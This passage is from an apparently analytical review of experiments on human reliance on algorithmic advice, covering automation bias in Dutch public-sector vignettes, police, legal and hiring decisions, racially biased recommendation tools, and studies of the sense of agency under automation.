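The differences among citizens are small enough to be due to chance. The difference among civil servants is statistically significant, but it runs against automation bias, since they followed the algorithm less than they followed the experts. The abstract is easy to misread because it describes the third experiment as "supporting our prior findings as to automation bias", when the prior finding was that there was no evidence of it.

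Few participants followed the score, which is stronger evidence against blind deference than the comparison between sources. Between 77% and 89% of each group dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation. The score may have had almost no effect, since about as many people in the first experiment's algorithm group followed it as dismissed the remaining teacher (11.2%), who had neither the lowest score nor the worst evaluation.

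It is less clear that the participants chose well. The vignette has no right answer, and someone who believes that a score is 95% accurate has some reason to prefer it to one colleague's written impression. The participants' preference for the written impression could reflect healthy independence, but it could also reflect algorithm aversion or, since the experts' score fared little better, a general preference for descriptions over numbers.

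### Advice that fits a stereotype

In the second and third experiments, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the surname of the teacher with the lowest score, a 4. Some participants saw three typical Dutch surnames. For others, the lowest-scoring teacher was named El Amrani, a surname common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, who often face negative stereotypes. Under selective adherence, participants would follow the low score more often when it was El Amrani's. The analysis covered only the 792 citizens and 1,203 civil servants of Dutch descent.

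| Dismissed the teacher with the lowest score | Dutch name | Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, all | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| Citizens, score from an algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, score from human experts | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, all | 8.3% | 5.0% |
| Civil servants, score from an algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, score from human experts | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude from the citizens' results that selective adherence persists when an algorithm replaces a human adviser, but the evidence for this is weak. The overall difference among citizens is statistically significant at the usual threshold only in a one-sided test (p = 0.042, compared with 0.083 in a two-sided test), which the researchers justify by having predicted the direction in advance. The difference also comes almost entirely from the group who thought human experts had produced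 the score, where dismissals doubled. In the algorithm group, the difference was one percentage point.

That contrast between the two groups could itself be due to chance (p = 0.147), so the experiment does not show that algorithms protect minorities from biased decisions. It also gives hardly any direct evidence that people followed an algorithm selectively, though other research makes that pattern more believable. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite experiments by Green and Chen in which lay people forecast whether American defendants would reoffend. Participants followed a risk score more closely when it predicted high risk for a black defendant or low risk for a white one. Survey experiments also tend to underestimate discrimination, because participants know which answer looks decent.

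### Whether a scandal changed officials' behaviour

Civil servants were less likely to dismiss the teacher with the lowest score if she had a Moroccan name, the opposite of what selective adherence predicts. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute both this and the civil servants' greater distrust of the algorithm to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

In December 2020, the parliamentary report *Unprecedented Injustice* described how the Dutch tax authorities had wrongly accused families of benefits fraud, many of them of Moroccan, Turkish or Antillean origin. A learning algorithm that used nationality as a predictor had flagged applications as high-risk. Officials checked these by hand, but the data protection authority ruled that their investigations were discriminatory too. Some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned in mid-January 2021, and the survey of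 civil servants began within three weeks.

When the researchers asked participants about the use of algorithms in public bodies, 63% said they were familiar with it, and 33% of all participants gave the scandal as their example. Among the 498 who were not familiar with such algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the experts, which is not a significant difference. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc take this as a sign that civil servants were reacting to the scandal and had no deeper distrust of algorithms.

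This inference is weaker than it looks. If the gap was 1.9 percentage points among officials unfamiliar with the scandal, it was about five points among the rest, but so few people in either group followed the score that the difference could well be due to chance. Officials who follow news about algorithms may also have been more sceptical before the scandal. Nobody surveyed civil servants before it broke, and the second and third experiments differed in population, survey panel and date, any of which could explain the different results.

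Civil servants may also have given the answers they thought they should, especially as the panel that recruited them had links to the government. The scandal would have increased that pressure, and so could have changed officials' survey answers without changing how they treat real applicants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc consider an authentic reaction more plausible, but their data cannot distinguish between the two explanations or show how long either effect would last.

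### Advice that fits an officer's own judgment

People may also favour advice that fits what their job has taught them. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested this in *‘Just like I thought’* (2023) with 124 Dutch police officers and a mock system that predicted escape routes, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing. Each officer read up to three cases (a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing) and chose one of two places to intercept the suspects.

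The researchers knew from interviews with other officers which place most of them would consider right. In the robbery, for example, the suspects had fled in a fast car, and one of the two places was near a motorway, the usual escape route for such offenders. The system randomly recommended either the expected place or the other one. In about half the cases, it also gave a one-sentence reason. Officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7. The table shows the average ratings across 294 completed cases.

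| Recommendation | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Against officers' usual judgment | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| In line with officers' usual judgment | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Agreement with officers' professional judgment raised their trust in a recommendation by about 0.4 points, and officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that supports their existing views, and less prone to automation bias. Their claim that officers only trust recommendations that confirm their views is overstated, since officers' trust in contrary recommendations was also above the midpoint of the scale.

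It is also debatable whether this is a bias. An officer who knows that robbers usually take the motorway has good reason to doubt a system that sends the patrol elsewhere. Calling that doubt a mistake would require knowing where the suspects went, which is impossible because the case is invented.

The published article also leaves out a group of officers who chose a place without any recommendation. Selten's (2021) master's thesis on the same experiment, *Can explainable ai mitigate decision-making errors induced by algorithms*, includes them. In the three cases combined, officers chose the expected place more often when the system recommended it than when they received no recommendation. Recommending the other place had no significant effect.

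The results for individual cases were less consistent. In the stabbing case, only 8% of officers without a recommendation chose the unexpected place. Significantly more did so when the system recommended it without giving a reason, which Selten interprets as a sign of automation bias. In the burglary case, officers without a recommendation split evenly between the two places, so the system had no shared professional judgment to contradict. Each group had only about 24 officers per case, so the results for single cases are uncertain.

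Giving officers reasons for the advice had no significant effect on their trust or on the place they chose. Selten and colleagues call this a sobering message for people who expect explanations to change how professionals use AI. But the experiment doesn't rule out a useful effect, because its estimate is compatible with anything from a slight loss of trust to a gain of 0.4 points, which would be as large as the effect of agreement. The reasons were also very simple. One told officers something they already knew, that robbers often flee by motorway.

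A good explanation of bad advice should make people trust it less by exposing the flaw, so more trust is not always the right goal. This experiment could not test whether explanations have that effect, because none of the recommendations was demonstrably wrong.

### What American police and lawyers say and do

*Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,019 Americans with experience in policing or legal work, including paralegals, lawyers and a few judges. In the first of three experiments, participants read short profiles of eight real defendants and estimated how likely each was to commit another felony within two years. They then saw a second estimate and could revise their own. Participants were told that the second estimate came from an algorithm, an experienced judge or a survey of people like themselves, but the number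 was the same whichever source was named.

The researchers calculated how much weight each participant gave to the advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

Someone who starts at 40%, sees advice of 60% and moves to 45% has given the advice a weight of 5 ÷ 20, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. Most participants trusted themselves more than any adviser, with 79% giving the advice a weight below 0.5. They gave the algorithm about 6% more weight than the judge, and the judge about 12% more than the survey. The preference for the algorithm over the judge was not robust, because final estimates were not significantly closer to the algorithm's advice than to the judge's.

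Many participants sounded more sceptical of algorithms in their written comments than they had been in practice. One wrote that algorithms "aren't super reliable for human behaviors" after changing their estimates to match the algorithm's. Another called algorithms good but gave the advice no weight. These are individual examples, but the mismatch between what participants said and did resembles that of the pilots who shut down a healthy engine and then described the correct rule on a questionnaire.

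The second experiment concerned facial recognition. Participants imagined being a judge whom the police had asked for a warrant to search a robbery suspect's home. Some read that an anonymous informant had recognised the suspect from footage on television, some that an eyewitness had recognised the suspect from a book of mugshots, and some that a facial recognition program had analysed the footage. The source was always 75% sure. Support for the warrant was nearly identical with the eyewitness and the program, and about 5% higher with either than with the informant.

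Algorithms did less well in the third experiment, which was about sentencing. Participants followed an algorithm's recommendation of a two-year sentence about as closely as a judge's, but less closely than a probation officer's or a prosecutor's. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that professionals may accept an algorithm's forecasts more readily than its recommendations about punishment. Alternatively, a lenient recommendation may be more persuasive from a prosecutor, who would normally want a longer sentence.

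None of the three experiments found that these professionals were averse to algorithms. But the researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice, not whether it made them more accurate, so the results can't show whether anyone relied on it too much.

### Wrong advice that people could check

Two experiments from 2026 used tasks with a right answer. In the first, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked teachers in Greece to review student work that carried a deliberately wrong score. The score was either too harsh or too lenient, and was labelled as coming from either a person or an AI system. According to the news site Silicon Canals, 1,339 teachers took part. In the harsh version, work worth eight points had a score of five, although the ticks on the page revealed the mistake.

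The researchers measured how far each teacher's revised mark was from the correct one. When the original mark was too harsh, this distance was 22% larger if that mark was labelled as coming from an AI rather than a person. When the original mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

Teachers' beliefs about the algorithm's ability and responsibility statistically explained over half of the effect for harsh scores. This part of the result is less certain because Goulas and colleagues randomised the labels but not the beliefs.

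The Greek result seems to contradict the Dutch ones, but the way the researchers measured influence might explain the difference. The Greek teachers could partly correct a mark, so the researchers could detect even a small pull towards the AI's score. The Dutch participants had to choose one of the teachers to dismiss, so someone half persuaded by the algorithm would look the same as someone who had ignored it. The direction of the error doesn't explain the difference, since a 4 for a well-regarded teacher is also a harsh score.

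*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports the other experiment, which compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were at most 25 years old and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then got a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, they could see enough of the aircraft to check the recommendation.

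When the AI gave wrong advice in these easier rounds, cadets switched to the wrong answer in about 8% of cases and the public in about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. Neither group switched significantly more often when the advice came from an AI than when it came from a human. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training, but this made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues suggest that cadets' military and AI training helps them judge when to trust a system.

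A simpler explanation is that cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have little reason to reject advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds measure a person's skill only roughly. They also surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when people had much more experience of AI.

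Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. This figure is probably too high. The number of trials used to calculate it is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the figure seems to include trials in which people kept a correct answer that the AI agreed with.

### Equal trust in people and machines

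Alon-Barkat and Busuioc counted automation bias only when people followed an algorithm more than an equivalent human expert. By this definition, people could rely too much on both without showing automation bias. In the first section's invented example, a computer's wrong advice led the worker to get at least nine decisions wrong that would otherwise have been right. If the same advice from a senior colleague had done the same harm, the difference between the two advisers' effects would be zero.

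In the warrant experiment, a realistic example, participants gave a face match about as much credit as an eyewitness who had looked through mugshots. Kennedy and colleagues point out that such eyewitnesses are unreliable, partly because they feel they have to pick somebody. Giving face matches similar credit is reassuring only if participants were right to trust the eyewitness that much.

A test of automation bias needs tasks with right answers, a comparison group that gets no advice, and contrary evidence that participants could use. The 1999 flight simulation had all three. The Dutch school board experiments had only the contrary evidence, and Selten's thesis had a comparison group but no right answers.

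Comparing human and machine advice is still useful for an agency that wants to replace a human adviser with a model. But an agency that introduces a score where staff had no adviser before needs to know the score's total effect, which the comparison doesn't measure. Even if staff rely equally on both kinds of advice, relying on a model can do more harm, because a model can repeat the same mistake in every similar case across an agency, while different human advisers tend to make different mistakes.

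### What vignettes leave out

Random assignment makes vignettes good at isolating a cause. Office records could hardly show whether officials distrust a score because it comes from an algorithm or because it tends to be wrong. In a vignette, researchers can keep the score the same and change only its stated source. But to do this, they simplify the work in ways that affect how people use advice.

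The Dutch experiments simplify workload most. Participants saw the score and a few lines of contrary evidence together, so they could not leave a file unopened, as a busy social worker might. Vignettes therefore mostly test whether people discount evidence they have seen, and miss the more ordinary failure of never looking for it.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also excluded citizens who failed an attention check or finished in under three minutes. These people may have been the most likely to accept advice without checking it. Selten used no attention check, arguing that it encourages people to think systematically, which they do not do when they make biased decisions. But the survey of civil servants also had no attention check, and it found no automation bias.

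People become complacent as they repeatedly see a system get things right, but the Dutch participants made a single decision about the teachers and had only read that the score was accurate. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think deference could grow as officials gain experience with reliable systems. It could also shrink if the systems make obvious mistakes, as it did among Dietvorst's participants.

Finally, in a vignette experiment no one loses a job or has to explain an override to a supervisor. This could distort the results in either direction. Having to justify overrides might push officials towards following the score, while fear of harming someone might make them check it more carefully. The effect of having no workload is more predictable: participants look more vigilant than they would be on a busy day. The low rates at which Dutch civil servants followed the advice are therefore best taken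 as evidence of what officials do when they have time to think and the conflict is obvious.

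## Experiments on hiring decisions

Recruiters read applications in bulk, often for less than a minute each, so they have more reason than the officials in the vignette experiments to leave some of the reading to a screening tool. That reason should grow as the tool improves. If an employer replaces a poor tool with a good one, recruiters may check its output so much less that the final decisions get worse. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper from Harvard Business School, Dell'Acqua modelled this idea formally and tested it on professional recruiters.

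### A model of when to stop checking

In the model, a recruiter has to hire or reject an applicant who is either good or bad. A tool gives the applicant a score, s, between 0 and 1, and the tool's precision, a, determines how well the score separates good applicants from bad ones. The probability density of a score is a·s^(a−1) for good applicants and a·(1−s)^(a−1) for bad ones. When a = 1, all scores are equally likely for both kinds of applicant, so the tool is useless. As a rises, good applicants' scores cluster near 1 and bad applicants' near 0.

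If a share p of all applicants are good, Bayes' rule gives the probability P that an applicant with score s is good:

P = p·s^(a−1) ÷ [p·s^(a−1) + (1−p)·(1−s)^(a−1)]

The recruiter can act on this probability or read the application carefully. A right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Careful reading always reveals the truth but reduces the value of the decision by C, which is less than 1/2, so reading is worth 1 − C. Acting on the score is worth P on average if the recruiter hires and 1 − P if the recruiter rejects. Reading is therefore better only when the score leaves enough doubt, with P between C and 1 − C.

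A more precise tool pushes P towards 0 or 1, so fewer applications fall in the doubtful range and the recruiter reads fewer of them. Some of the unread applications will have misleading scores. The table applies Dell'Acqua's equations to an invented case in which half the applicants are good and reading an application lowers the recruiter's payoff by 0.1.

| Precision (a) | Tool's accuracy alone | Applications read | Accuracy of final decisions | Recruiter's average payoff |
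|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 0.90 |
| 2 | 75% | 80% | 99.0% | 0.91 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 41% | 98.4% | 0.94 |
| 5 | 96.9% | 10% | 99.3% | 0.98 |

As the tool improves, the final decisions get worse and then better again. The recruiter gains from every improvement, because the effort saved outweighs the extra mistakes. An employer who cares only about mistakes would prefer the 75% tool to the 87.5% one. So this result requires only that the recruiter bears the effort of reading while the employer bears most of the harm from mistakes, not that the recruiter is lazy or irrational.

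The result depends on C, the effort that reading takes. If C is 0.3 instead of 0.1, moving from the 75% tool to the 87.5% tool raises the accuracy of final decisions from 91% to 94%. The model therefore proves that a better tool can make joint decisions worse, but not that it usually will.

The model also assumes that careful reading never fails, which is why a useless tool produces perfect decisions in the first row. Dell'Acqua accepts that this is unrealistic and argues that the same tension would remain without it. But the assumption excludes cases where a recruiter's careful judgment is less accurate than the tool, and where keeping the recruiter alert therefore gains little. It also leads to the conclusion that algorithm aversion can only help, which would not hold for the participants in Dietvorst's experiments, whose forecasts were worse than the algorithm's.

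### The test with 181 recruiters

Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters through a freelance platform at their usual rates, which averaged about $40 an hour, and offered a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter judged 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview. Dell'Acqua told them to consider only mathematical ability and built the applications from an international survey that had tested adults' maths skills, so every decision had a right answer.

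Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to one of three tools or to none, with about 45 in each group. Those with a tool read beforehand that it was right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time. Dell'Acqua calls these "bad", "good" and "perfect" AI. Everyone judged four applications unaided and eight more with their assigned tool, if they had one, and learned the right answer after each. The results come from the remaining 32 applications, on which recruiters got no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The figures below adjust for differences between recruiters.

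| Tool | Recommendations followed | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 30 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Perfect | 85% | 84.8% | 19 |

Recruiters with the 85% tool were one percentage point less accurate than those with the 75% tool, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The claim that the better tool produced worse decisions rests on another measure, a 10-point scale that also counts how confident recruiters were in each decision. The group without a tool averaged 7.08 on this scale, and the 75% tool raised the score by 0.29 and the 85% tool by 0.08. The difference between the tools was borderline significant (p = 0.06, or 0.05 after further adjustments).

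The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the 75% tool spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% tool, though both groups opened about the same number of sections. This doesn't fit the model well. If better tools reduce effort, recruiters with no tool should have worked hardest, but they took about as long as those with the 85% tool or even the perfect one. The 85% tool may not have made anyone less attentive. Instead, the 75% tool may have slowed recruiters down, perhaps because they had to reconcile their own impression with advice they only half trusted.

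The rates at which recruiters followed each tool allow a rough estimate of how often they accepted wrong advice. For the 85% tool, the rates imply that recruiters followed about 78% of its correct recommendations and 48% of its wrong ones. Unaided recruiters made the wrong decision only 28% of the time, so the tool probably caused some errors, although it may have erred mostly on applicants who were hard to judge anyway. The same calculation for the 75% tool implies that recruiters followed only 5% of its wrong recommendations. That is implausibly low given their unaided accuracy, so the 53% rate at which they followed this tool may be unreliable.

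### The popular summary and the paper's tables

Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* brought the experiment to a wide audience, and Big Think also published part of its summary of the experiment. According to the book, recruiters with high-quality AI became lazy, followed it blindly, did not improve over time, and made worse decisions than recruiters with low-quality AI or none.

The tables support only part of this. Recruiters with the 85% tool were slightly more accurate than those with no tool, though not significantly. They rejected about a quarter of its recommendations, so they did not follow it blindly, and even recruiters who had read that their tool was almost always right rejected 15%. Accuracy also rose between the first and second halves of the main task, from about 73% to 76% with the 85% tool and from 74% to 77% with the 75% tool. Dell'Acqua's abstract may have contributed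 to the mistake, since it mentions learning only in the group with the worse tool.

Dell'Acqua also reports that the 75% tool helped mainly experienced recruiters. It raised accuracy by 3.1 points among recruiters who said they had considerable experience and by 0.4 points among the others. But the margins of error are large enough that the difference could be due to chance.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, compares the recruiters with the tools working alone. Recruiters with the 75% accurate tool were right about 75% of the time, so their changes to its recommendations made no overall difference to accuracy. Recruiters with the 85% accurate tool were right 74% of the time, so their changes lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Collins concludes that employers should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them attentive.

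Some evidence from real hiring supports this. The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites research by Hoffman and colleagues on 15 service-sector firms, where managers who made more exceptions to a job test's recommendations tended to end up with worse hires. But Dell'Acqua's recruiters had an unusually narrow task, because they had to ignore everything except maths. Their better tool was also the most accurate that any of about 400 software engineers had built from the same survey. A recruiter with relevant information that the tool lacks, such as why an applicant left their last job, may have more to contribute. Collins's argument is convincing for the few jobs where one measurable quality settles the decision.

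Collins also questions what caused the differences between the groups. The instructions described the 85% tool as performing "very well" with "a few mistakes" and the 75% tool as performing "well" with "some mistakes". Recruiters may have responded more to this wording than to the accuracy figures. They could have learned little from eight practice applications, in which the better tool would make about one mistake and the worse tool about two. Collins expects a repeat of the experiment to reproduce the difference in time but not the difference in accuracy. If the wording mattered most, an employer could keep the better tool and describe it more cautiously.

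### Recommendations that favour one race

A tool's average accuracy doesn't show which applicants it treats unfairly. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people would correct a racially biased tool or pass its bias on. The participants were 528 American adults from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Many had a little experience of hiring, but they were not HR professionals.

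Participants made 1,526 usable decisions about 16 occupations, half of them high-status (such as nurse practitioner) and half low-status (such as housekeeper). In each scenario, they had four minutes to choose three of five applicants to interview. Two white men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men were about equally qualified, and the fifth applicant was clearly unsuitable. Anyone who avoided the unsuitable applicant therefore had to choose two people from one racial group and one from the other. Names and membership of student or cultural groups indicated the applicants' race.

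Participants made their first decision without AI. They then saw three sets of simulated recommendations in random order: neutral, moderately biased and severely biased. The severely biased AI recommended both applicants of one race and neither of the other. The moderately biased AI either favoured white applicants at the rates found in real language models, about 74% for high-status jobs and 77% for low-status ones, or favoured non-white applicants at the same rates. The table shows how often participants chose more white than non-white applicants.

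| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favour white applicants | 75% | 70% |
| Severely favour white applicants | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favour non-white applicants | 25% | 23% |
| Severely favour non-white applicants | 9% | 14% |

Without AI, participants showed no clear racial preference. With biased AI, they largely reproduced its preferences, whichever racial group it favored. Under moderate bias, they chose candidates at rates that did not differ significantly from the AI's. Under severe bias, their choices were slightly less biased than the AI's, but they still sided with it in about 85% to 90% of decisions.

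This is strong evidence that human review can fail to remove a tool's bias, but weaker evidence of automation bias. The four main applicants were equally qualified, so participants had no evidence of merit to weigh against the recommendations, and following them to break a tie did not lower the quality of the choice. Each participant also saw only one severely biased set, which gave them little chance to recognise a pattern. A recruiter with many equally good applications would be in the same position, so an employer could end up discriminating without any recruiter intending to.

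Participants' opinions of the AI did not reliably indicate how much it influenced them. Among those who called its recommendations poor, severe bias towards non-white applicants still cut the probability of favouring white applicants for high-status jobs by about 45 percentage points. People who said the recommendations were unimportant changed their choices by only 4 points on average when severe bias matched racial stereotypes, but by 49 when it contradicted them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that stereotypical bias is easier to notice. Participants may also have felt more comfortable accepting advice that favoured minorities. These analyses were exploratory, and participants rated the AI only after using it.

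Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing applicants. This test measures how quickly people pair racial groups with words or pictures that suggest high or low status, and employers sometimes use such tests in bias training. Taking it first appeared to raise preferences for Black and Hispanic applicants for high-status jobs by about 13 percentage points. The overall interaction between test order and job status was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The finding also concerns which applicants people preferred for each type of job, not whether they followed the AI less, so it only weakly supports using the test to protect against biased tools.

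An article by Norton (2026), *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, appears to refer to this experiment, but its headline wrongly describes the participants as recruiters and the highest result as a general rate.

Professionals followed a biased AI much less closely in an experiment by the European Commission's research centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for either a job or a loan. The HR professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had added up numbers, and the bankers' pay depended on how much an applicant they chose had repaid. Some participants had help from an AI that favoured men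 and Germans, some had help from one that ignored gender and nationality, and some had no AI help. The instructions told those with an AI which kind it was.

Even when the AI clearly favoured one applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. This weak influence still changed who was chosen. Participants without AI favoured women, while those with the discriminatory AI favoured men. So a low rate of following a tool's advice does not guarantee that reviewers have removed its bias.

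### Selectors making real decisions

None of these experiments led to an actual hire. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) studied real decisions at a selective American university, where admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application. The researchers had trained two similarly accurate models on slightly different sets of past admissions decisions. For each of 19,545 applications, they randomly chose which model's score to show. The two models' scores differed for 14,305 applicants, by about two points on average.

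Applicants who happened to get the higher of the two models' scores were only 0.42 percentage points more likely to be admitted, a difference that is not statistically significant. The difference would have been larger if officers had relied heavily on the score. Larger disagreements between the models did not have consistently larger effects, and there was no clear effect among applicants who scored 9 or 10 on at least one model.

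Lee and colleagues calculate that the data rule out an effect of more than about one percentage point. Only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so one point would raise an applicant's chance by roughly a quarter. The experiment rules out anything like the influence that Wilson and colleagues found, but a smaller effect could still matter to applicants.

The experiment also doesn't show that the officers ignored the scores. They may have used them as a rough guide and discounted small differences. Every officer saw a score for every application, so the experiment couldn't test whether having scores at all made officers read less, which was Dell'Acqua's question. It also can't show whether the officers chose well, because there is no agreed standard for whom a university should admit.

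Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, fell between these extremes. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies for which an AI had recommended candidates. Where recruiters looked at the recommendations, a woman's chance of being near the top of the list was 0.71 times a man's. Her chance of being contacted from the list was 0.79 times a man's, so recruiters reduced the imbalance without removing it. The ratio was 0.85 when candidates from the recruiters' own searches were included, compared with 0.81 where recruiters had skipped the recommendations.

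Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and AI together produced the fairest lists. But recruiters decided when to look at the recommendations, often based on the job's difficulty or industry, so differences between the jobs could explain the gap between 0.81 and 0.85. Jobindex also hid candidates' names, photographs and gender, so the recruiters probably reduced the AI's gender bias unintentionally, by choosing on somewhat different criteria.

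### Why the results differ

The studies probably conflict in large part because their participants had different amounts of other information. Wilson's participants had almost nothing except the recommendations to separate the applicants. The admissions officers had essays, references and the university's priorities, and their scores came from models of the university's past decisions, so much of the information in a score was already in the file. The university also presented the score as a rough aid for directing attention, not as a recommendation to admit or reject. Finally, the advice varied much more in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, which compared opposite recommendations, than in the one by Lee and colleagues, which compared scores that usually differed by a point or two.

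Expertise is a weaker explanation. It fits the contrast between Wilson's lay participants and the European professionals, and Logg and colleagues also found that professionals relied less on algorithms. But hiring experience made no clear difference among Wilson's participants, and Dell'Acqua's professional recruiters seem to have followed about half of the wrong recommendations from the 85% tool. Professionals may simply be more inclined to use their own judgment, and whether that improves or worsens their decisions depends on how good the tool is compared with them.

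Pay doesn't explain the differences well either. Wilson's participants received a flat fee, so accepting the recommendations was the easiest way to finish. Yet the European professionals lost money by ignoring good advice, and so did the recruiters who overruled a perfect tool. A bonus gives people a reason to decide well, but it doesn't show them whether their own judgment is better than the tool's. In follow-up interviews, the European professionals complained that they had no feedback on how well they or the AI were doing.

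Nobody has varied these factors separately, and no experiment reviewed here has tested recruiters with a tool that recommends visibly weaker applicants of one race. Such an experiment could give some recruiters sparse applications and others detailed ones, and pay half of each group for accuracy. If recruiters followed the tool even when a detailed application plainly contradicted it, that would be much stronger evidence of automation bias than if they followed it when applicants seemed equally qualified.

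## Experiments on the sense of agency and responsibility

A recruiter who interviews the top three people on a ranked list has made a decision, but it may not feel like their own. Psychologists study the feeling that a decision is one's own as part of the sense of agency, the experience of controlling one's actions. Experimenters can change this sense within minutes. They measure it in two ways, and the results often conflict when people work with a computer.

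### Ratings and reproduced intervals

For explicit measures, researchers ask people after a task to rate how much control they had or how responsible they feel, for example on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers are easy to interpret, but people can easily adjust them. Someone who has just caused a simulated death has a reason to report little responsibility, and a professional who wants to look in charge has a reason to report a lot.

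Implicit measures of the sense of agency rely on an illusion about time instead of asking people directly. When people press a key and hear a tone shortly afterwards, they usually perceive the gap as shorter than an equal gap between two events they only watched. This effect is called temporal binding, or intentional binding. Early experiments tied it to voluntary action. As Tanaka (2024) recounts in *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling*, the perceived gap grew when magnetic stimulation of the brain triggered the movement. The shortening also disappeared when people believed that their action had not caused the tone. Many researchers therefore treat the amount of shortening as an indirect measure of the sense of agency.

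One method is to ask people to hold down a key for as long as the gap seemed to last. In the invented example below, the real gap is always 800 milliseconds.

| Situation | Reproduced gap | Reproduced ÷ real |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the computer cause the tone | 880 ms | 1.10 |
| Causing the tone alone | 760 ms | 0.95 |
| Causing the tone with a computer partner present | 720 ms | 0.90 |

Binding is the drop in the estimated interval from the watching condition. The drop is 0.15 (120 ms) for the person acting alone and 0.20 (160 ms) for the same person with a partner. The larger drop would suggest that the partner strengthened the sense of agency. The watching condition is needed because some people underestimate every interval, whether or not they caused anything.

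### Sharing a flight with an autopilot

In an early attempt to apply this to automation, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues in France (2012, *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*) asked 13 people with no particular expertise in flying to supervise a simulated aircraft and change its course when another plane blocked the route. At the lowest level of automation, participants chose a new heading, entered it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it. At each higher level, the computer took over another of these steps, until participants only watched.

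With each step that the computer took over, participants perceived a longer gap between when the command was engaged and when a message reported the result. They also rated their own part in causing the manoeuvre lower. Both measures therefore indicated less agency, and they were strongly correlated within each person (0.84 on average, ignoring the sign). That average is less impressive than it looks because each person's correlation rests on only four points, one per level of automation. The perceived gap also did not vary significantly with automation when the actual delay was shortest (750 milliseconds).

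The first change is the most relevant to algorithmic advice. The computer chose the heading, but participants still entered and engaged it. Both measures fell, although participants' physical actions were the same and they had lost only the choice. Their lower ratings were accurate because they had contributed less, so a fall in felt agency is not in itself an error.

### Advice on whether to fire

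Algorithmic advisers, unlike autopilots, leave the person's formal power intact. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) built a task to study this in *Fire! Do Not Fire!* and tested it on 31 Belgian military cadets who played drone operators. Each cadet saw a grid with groups of ten allied soldiers and, in most trials, one enemy. If the cadet held fire, the enemy would kill five allies. An attack would kill the enemy but might also kill allies nearby, with a probability that fell from 50% in the adjacent cells to 10% five cells away.

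In the hard trials, cadets had to compare expected deaths. Ten allies three cells from the enemy each had a 30% risk of dying in an attack, so an attack would kill three on average, fewer than the five who would die without one. With 20 allies at that distance, an attack would kill six on average, so holding fire was better. In one block of trials, cadets got only a basic visual aid for judging distance. In another, they also saw a colour scale of the risk, and in a third, a yes-or-no recommendation based on expected deaths.

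On a scale from −100 to 100, cadets rated their responsibility for their decisions at 84 with the basic aid, 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendation, though the last two ratings did not differ significantly. They had the same two buttons in every block, so their power to decide did not change. Binding did not differ significantly between the kinds of assistance. Cadets chose the option with the lowest expected losses slightly more often with the recommendation (96%) than with the risk scale (93%), but not significantly more often than with the basic aid (94%). Feeling less responsible evidently did not make them choose much worse, but the advice was good, so they had little opportunity to go wrong.

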